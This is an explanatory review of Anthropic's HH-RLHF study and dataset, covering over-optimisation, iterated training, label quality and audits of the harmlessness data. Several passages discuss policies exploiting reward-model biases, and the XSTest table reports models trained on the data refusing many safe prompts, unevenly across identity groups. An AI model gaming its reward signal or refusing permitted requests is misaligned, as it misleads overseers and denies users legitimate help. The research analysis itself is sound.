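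Workers clearly preferred the online assistants to those trained on the static data. That comparison was not quite fair, because the online assistants had about 20% more data and better training settings. The researchers therefore trained two more assistants for helpfulness, with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One used the 44,000 base comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the base, rejection-sampling and online tranches. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixed data.

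This shows that comparisons between better responses are more useful than the same number between weaker ones. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the online tranche, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs no newly trained policy. The researchers also thought worker quality had probably improved during the project, which would have favoured the later data.

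The final preference model was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the base tranche, 70% from the rejection-sampling tranche and 67% from the online tranche. Choosing between responses got harder as the responses improved, even for a model trained on all three tranches.

It also overestimated the online assistants. Its scores predicted much higher Elo ratings than the workers' choices gave them, and Bai and colleagues found several possible reasons:

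- In training, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. With workers, the assistants under test wrote every response in the conversation. When the researchers had the preference model score those actual conversations, a large part of the gap disappeared.
- Score differences may not add up. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2, people should choose the better response 88% of the time in each case. Adding the gaps predicts that they will choose A over C 98% of the time, which may be too high even if both original predictions are right.
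- The preference model may simply have overrated the policy's responses, as in the split-half test.

So only part of the gap is evidence of over-optimisation.

### The comparison with professional writers

Anthropic also compared its online assistants with writers hired on Upwork, who were chosen for their earlier work and good reviews. The writers composed conversations between a user and an ideal assistant. For each of their prompts, the researchers generated 17 responses from an assistant and took the one that the preference model ranked in the middle. Workers preferred the helpful and harmless assistant's response to the writer's 56% of the time (57% in the paper's introduction), and preferred the response of an assistant trained only for helpfulness to the writer's 51% of the time.

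Bai and colleagues advised caution about the result. Many of the prompts were "softball questions", such as a vague request to explain fracking, and were unlike tasks for which someone would really need an assistant. They expected they could write plenty of questions on which people would do better. The result also conflicted with other tests, in which the helpfulness-only assistant had done better.

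The preference model generally scored the assistants above the writers too, but the researchers noted that this might largely reflect over-optimisation, since the assistants had been trained to maximise its scores. The workers could also misjudge answers. The assistant could make obvious errors, such as insisting that five is greater than seven, but when asked about the origin of the word "gaol", it made subtle mistakes that most readers would need a reference book to spot. People stop penalising errors that subtle, so training no longer discourages them.

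### Fresh data against fixed data

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of repeated data collection. If a policy covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, its final gold score should be β · d · log k higher than with a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four.

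Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested iterated RLHF with small models over four rounds, using a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never fully disappeared, and for most methods the gains flattened after three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than using only the latest. Starting each policy afresh was safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation. Anthropic had both pooled its comparisons and started each policy afresh in 2022.

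Repeating the training may also introduce a problem, because the policy writes the responses that the next preference model trains on and so influences how that model will score it. In *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show that the standard policy update does not account for this influence, and argue that the omission leads to what they call alignment collapse.

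Researchers have since made the same comparison for DPO. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that repeated rounds beat a single fixed dataset at every model size tested, partly because they provide more data and more variety. *CroCo* (2026) found the opposite when training a 9-billion-parameter model for Danish. Training on a fixed dataset produced an early and lasting improvement, whereas training on fresh responses left the model's performance about the same.

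The difference probably comes from who judged the fresh responses. Anthropic collected new human choices along with the new responses, while the Danish experiment scored them with an external reward model that nobody updated, so the policy could learn to exploit that model's biases. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which a small model supplied the labels and became less reliable as the policy's responses moved away from those it had learned to judge.

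Older data can still be useful. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that a model's own fresh responses help most with mathematics and coding, where answers are right or wrong, while responses from other sources help more with open-ended tasks such as creative writing. Mixing the two worked better than using either alone.

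## How good is the released dataset, and how has it been used?

Researchers outside Anthropic could train on the comparisons from its weekly rounds of data collection, even though they could not repeat the rounds themselves. When the paper appeared, Anthropic had released only the helpfulness comparisons, and Bai and colleagues promised to release the harmlessness comparisons later. Anthropic's public repository now contains both, along with transcripts from a separate project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which Ganguli and colleagues published in 2022.

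### What is in the release

Each comparison is a pair of texts, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the harmlessness data, red-teamers picked the more harmful response, so the "chosen" text is the other one. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) reports 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing. The dataset probably leaves out the few red-teaming comparisons made with rejection sampling, since Anthropic says all the harmlessness data came from its base models. The files don't include how strongly a worker preferred one response over the other, or which worker made each comparison.

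Each transcript from Ganguli and colleagues is a complete conversation between a red-teamer and an assistant. It comes with the red-teamer's description of what they tried, their rating of how well it worked, and a harmlessness score from a preference model. For a sample of the attempts, other workers added short tags describing the attack. Researchers can use the transcripts to study how people attack a model, but can't train a preference model on them in the usual way, because they include no alternative responses to compare.

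AIKosh, the Indian government's catalogue of datasets, lists the dataset under an MIT licence, which allows almost any use, in its entry *Anthropic HH-RLHF*. Anthropic says it intends the data for research, especially research that can make models less harmful. Bai and colleagues cautioned that the red-teaming data are "likely not ideal for teaching good behavior". This warning matters most to anyone who trains a chatbot to imitate the chosen responses.

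Bai and colleagues wanted it to become normal to release alignment data. They argued that mistakes with AI would do more harm as it grew more powerful, and that researchers can't check one another's safety work if each company keeps its data to itself. Companies that train on conversations with their users can cite privacy to justify keeping the data secret, so they proposed collecting alignment data separately from commercial data and sharing it openly. They accepted that people can misuse language models, but thought that "no such argument can be made for alignment data".

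This goes too far. In the same paper, they warn that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train it to be harmful. Researchers had already done something like this by accident, when a bug made GPT-2 learn to write negative text. With HH-RLHF, someone would only need to swap the two labels.

### How far the labels can be trusted

Anthropic's researchers labelled about 320 of the test comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Bai and colleagues called this poor compared with the agreement rates in the summarisation work and InstructGPT. They suspected the sample was unusually hard, because their preference models also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. With so few examples, chance could move the agreement rate by about 5 points either way.

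An agreement rate of 63% doesn't mean that 37% of the labels are wrong. Suppose that one response in each pair really is better, and that two people each pick it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If a researcher and a crowdworker each pick the better response 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they agree 62.5% of the time. The reported agreement rate would therefore fit workers who are right 75% of the time, if the researchers are no more accurate. Many pairs may also have no better response, in which case disagreement isn't an error.

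Anthropic selected its regular workers for their writing rather than their agreement with other people's judgements, partly because writing was easier to check. Bai and colleagues also thought human feedback was most useful for intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise, and people can be expected to disagree somewhat on such judgements.

Whether low agreement is a fault depends on the workers' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Workers may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule any label they dislike. They may provide evidence, for example about whether a response is true or whether their community would find it offensive. Or they may have the authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the wider population and the designers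 have agreed to follow their decisions. Coyne argues that agreement rates are a sensible check on labels that extend the designers' judgement or give evidence about facts, but not on labels that reflect a population's opinions or carry authority, because people in a population may disagree.

HH-RLHF doesn't fit any of these roles neatly. The workers followed their own intuitions rather than company policy, and Anthropic didn't choose them to represent the public, so their labels don't carry the authority of either. The labels are easiest to defend as evidence of what one group of people liked, in which case the 63% figure doesn't measure mistakes. The figure is more worrying for factual questions, where one response can be plainly wrong and the researchers didn't expect workers to check.

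Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that such labels always express a preference. They cite survey research in which people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. They accept that a choice between a clearly good response and a clearly bad one probably reflects a real preference, but think that people judging harm or political neutrality may make up an answer on the spot. In tests on two other datasets, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this check on HH-RLHF, because the released comparisons don't identify the workers.

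### What the harmlessness data contain

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read 4,200 of the conversations marked as the harmless choice, about 10% of the total. They checked whether each chosen response was acceptable by itself, whereas the workers who labelled the data had only decided which of two responses was worse.

The auditors judged only 11.8% of the preferred responses acceptable, because the assistant refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by producing stray punctuation, repeating the question or misunderstanding it. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and were preferred only because the alternative was worse. The auditors did the labelling themselves and labelled each conversation only once, so the exact shares are uncertain, but more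 than 38% of the labels would have to be wrong for most of the responses to be acceptable.

The red-teaming prompts were just as mixed. Some workers asked about violent crime and bestiality, while others asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup, or whether time only flows forward. The dataset has no severity labels, so preference model training gives the alphabet soup question the same weight as a request for help with an assault.

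In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) classified 6,501 texts from the full dataset by the human value they expressed. The most common values were seeking information (37%) and gaining knowledge (31%), and the least common was justice and rights (3%). They also used a model to classify the whole dataset, and the mix of values was almost identical in chosen and rejected texts, so these figures describe what people talked about more than what they preferred.

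### When relative order is enough

A preference model can learn from a comparison even when both responses are bad, which makes the audit's findings less damning than they look. The model's training loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so comparing a detailed burglary plan with a vague one still teaches it that the vague one is less harmful. Anthropic also never trained its assistant to imitate the chosen responses, so the assistant didn't directly learn to copy the bad ones.

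Relative order is less useful once reinforcement learning begins, because the preference model then has to rank a thoughtful refusal above a confused one, and its training data contains few such comparisons. The data contains many in which a confused reply beats a harmful one, so "I don't understand" can score well as an answer to a dangerous request.

The defence fails outright for methods that imitate the chosen responses, and DPO usually starts this way. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, derive a score for each response from the policy itself:

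r = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy assigns to response y, π₀(y) is the probability it assigned before this stage of training, and β, often 0.1, controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point. These scores go into the same loss that Anthropic used for its preference models, so training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one.

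DPO still uses only the relative order of the responses. But as Chehbouni and colleagues explain, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the chosen responses, and reported that DPO then did better on HH-RLHF than other methods. For the harmlessness data, this fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the chosen responses, 43.7% of which are harmful.

### What models learned from it

Chehbouni and colleagues used this recipe to train GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B. They chose older models without extensive safety training so that any safe behaviour would come from the dataset. They trained each one on the helpfulness data alone, on the full dataset, and on a version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young". Then they tested the models on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that resemble them.

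| Model | Training data | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.74% | 61.24% |
| GPT-2 large | No identity terms | 23.18% | 49.18% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.08% | 1.40% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.00% | 44.24% |
| Pythia 2.8B | No identity terms | 17.17% | 39.34% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.13% | 0.98% |
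| OPT 2.7B | Full | 25.95% | 62.54% |
| OPT 2.7B | No identity terms | 21.41% | 59.30% |

The harmlessness data clearly taught the models to refuse, but the table probably overstates how much safer they became. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so they may have also counted responses in which the models apologised for not understanding. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of responses from GPT-2 trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% when it was trained on the helpfulness data alone.

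Refusals also depended on which group a prompt mentioned. The researchers took 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination and inserted each of the 50 identity terms in turn. On safe prompts, GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the time when the term was "African American" and 88% when it was "Hispanic", but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming prompts, while "young" and "old" are more common in the helpfulness prompts. A model can learn from many comparisons that refusals are usually preferred when a prompt mentions Muslims, even though no single comparison can mark a prompt as bad, because both responses answer the same one.

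Removing the prompts with identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts for GPT-2 and OPT, which supports this explanation. However, refusals of unsafe prompts fell for all three models. Some of the change may have come from having less red-teaming data. Removing the same amount of data at random would have tested this.

### Why estimates of label errors differ so much

Song and colleagues looked for labels that clash with those of similar comparisons. For each comparison, they found the 15 with the most similar prompts and showed them one at a time to the language model Qwen3.5-9B as worked examples. They measured how much each example changed the probability the model gave to the worker's choice, and flagged the comparisons where the changes were most unusual.

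This flagged 450 pairs in the test set. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged each one alongside the similar comparison that contradicted it most, and confirmed 191 errors. The researchers had Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 repeat the judging. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The models differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong.

The 38 errors are 0.4% of the test set, but that is a minimum, because the three models were run on few of the comparisons that hadn't been flagged. Gemini marked the label as wrong in 31.5% of the flagged comparisons and 18.4% of a random selection. Going by Gemini alone, nearly a fifth of the test labels are wrong, and the search missed most of them.

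Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give a much higher estimate of 38.97% in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for mislabelled data. They counted 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they apparently split each pair and labelled the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. That creates errors that weren't in the comparisons. If a worker chose between two good recipes, the rejected recipe is now labelled "bad", and a program that evaluates it by itself will reasonably flag that label as wrong. Similarly, if the chosen response to a harmful request is itself harmful, it is now labelled "good".

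Their results for other datasets fit this explanation. The same program flagged only 1.4% to 6.1% of samples in three datasets with individually scored responses, but 47.8% in SHP, which, like HH-RLHF, consists of comparisons.

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and workers choosing differently | 37% of about 320 comparisons |
| Chehbouni and colleagues | Chosen "harmless" conversations that are harmful | 43.7% of 4,200 |
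| Pan and colleagues | Single responses whose label looks wrong to Cleanlab | 38.97% of 321,600 |
| Song and colleagues | Random test comparisons that one AI judge blames | 18.4% |
| Song and colleagues | Test errors that three AI judges all confirm | 38, from 450 flagged pairs |

Only the two results from Song and colleagues come close to estimating how often workers picked the wrong response, and both depend on which responses the AI judges preferred.

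Song and colleagues also tested whether correcting the training labels helps. They flagged 8,500 training comparisons, used Gemini to judge these against similar comparisons, and found 3,873 faulty ones across both groups. They reversed or deleted nearly all of the faulty comparisons and trained Qwen3.5-9B with DPO. Its accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45% to 68.96%, or about 44 more correct answers out of 8,535. Deleting every flagged comparison, with no AI judge, gave 68.79%. On 142 test comparisons whose labels Gemini had reversed, the best version gained 3.5 points, which is only five comparisons. Each version had one full training run, though the repaired data also did better on the reversed comparisons when the researchers repeated the last part of training five times.

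The repairs affected only about 2.4% of the training data, so the small gains don't show that label errors are harmless. They suggest, though, that a model can avoid learning some errors. A model trained on the uncorrected data agreed with only 41% of the labels that Gemini had found faulty, compared with 71% of the labels in a clean set. It had apparently learned the opposite of the faulty labels from other, more consistent comparisons.

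### A standard test for new methods

By the time Chehbouni and colleagues did their audit, the 2022 paper had more than 1,000 citations, and more than 200 models had been trained on its data. They surveyed 100 of the citing papers that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant. Fewer than half were about safety. Most used the dataset to test methods for learning from preferences, or cited the paper as background. Half mentioned the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as a drawback of safety, although Bai and colleagues had attributed some of that conflict to how they collected the data.

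HH-RLHF suits research that compares training methods because it is large, free and already in the format DPO needs. Researchers can train the same model on the same comparisons with two methods, so a difference in results reflects the methods. Label errors matter less here because both methods learn from the same ones, but they still make small differences hard to interpret, particularly when one method is better at ignoring bad labels.

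Accuracy on the test set is less useful for judging current models. Qwen3.5-9B, a 2026 model, reached about 69% after training on the data, while Anthropic's final preference model in 2022 scored between 67% and 74% depending on the tranche. The older model was much larger, so the comparison isn't exact, but four years of progress would surely have produced a higher score if the labels had allowed it. When Song and colleagues asked three newer models which response was better, the models disagreed with the workers about 37% of the time. On the labels that all three AI judges had confirmed as errors, the models disagreed with the workers 87% to 95% of the time, and each of those answers was scored as wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the judges and the models may share some biases, so this doesn't prove that the workers were wrong.

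The responses also all came from Anthropic's 2022 models, and a model that can tell a confused answer from a harmful one may still choose poorly between two good answers from a current assistant. If a current model behaves well after training on HH-RLHF with a new method, researchers cannot conclude that the method made it safe, because current models usually have safety training already and may have seen this dataset during it. To isolate the method's effect, researchers need to compare the trained model with the same model before training and with a copy trained using another method.
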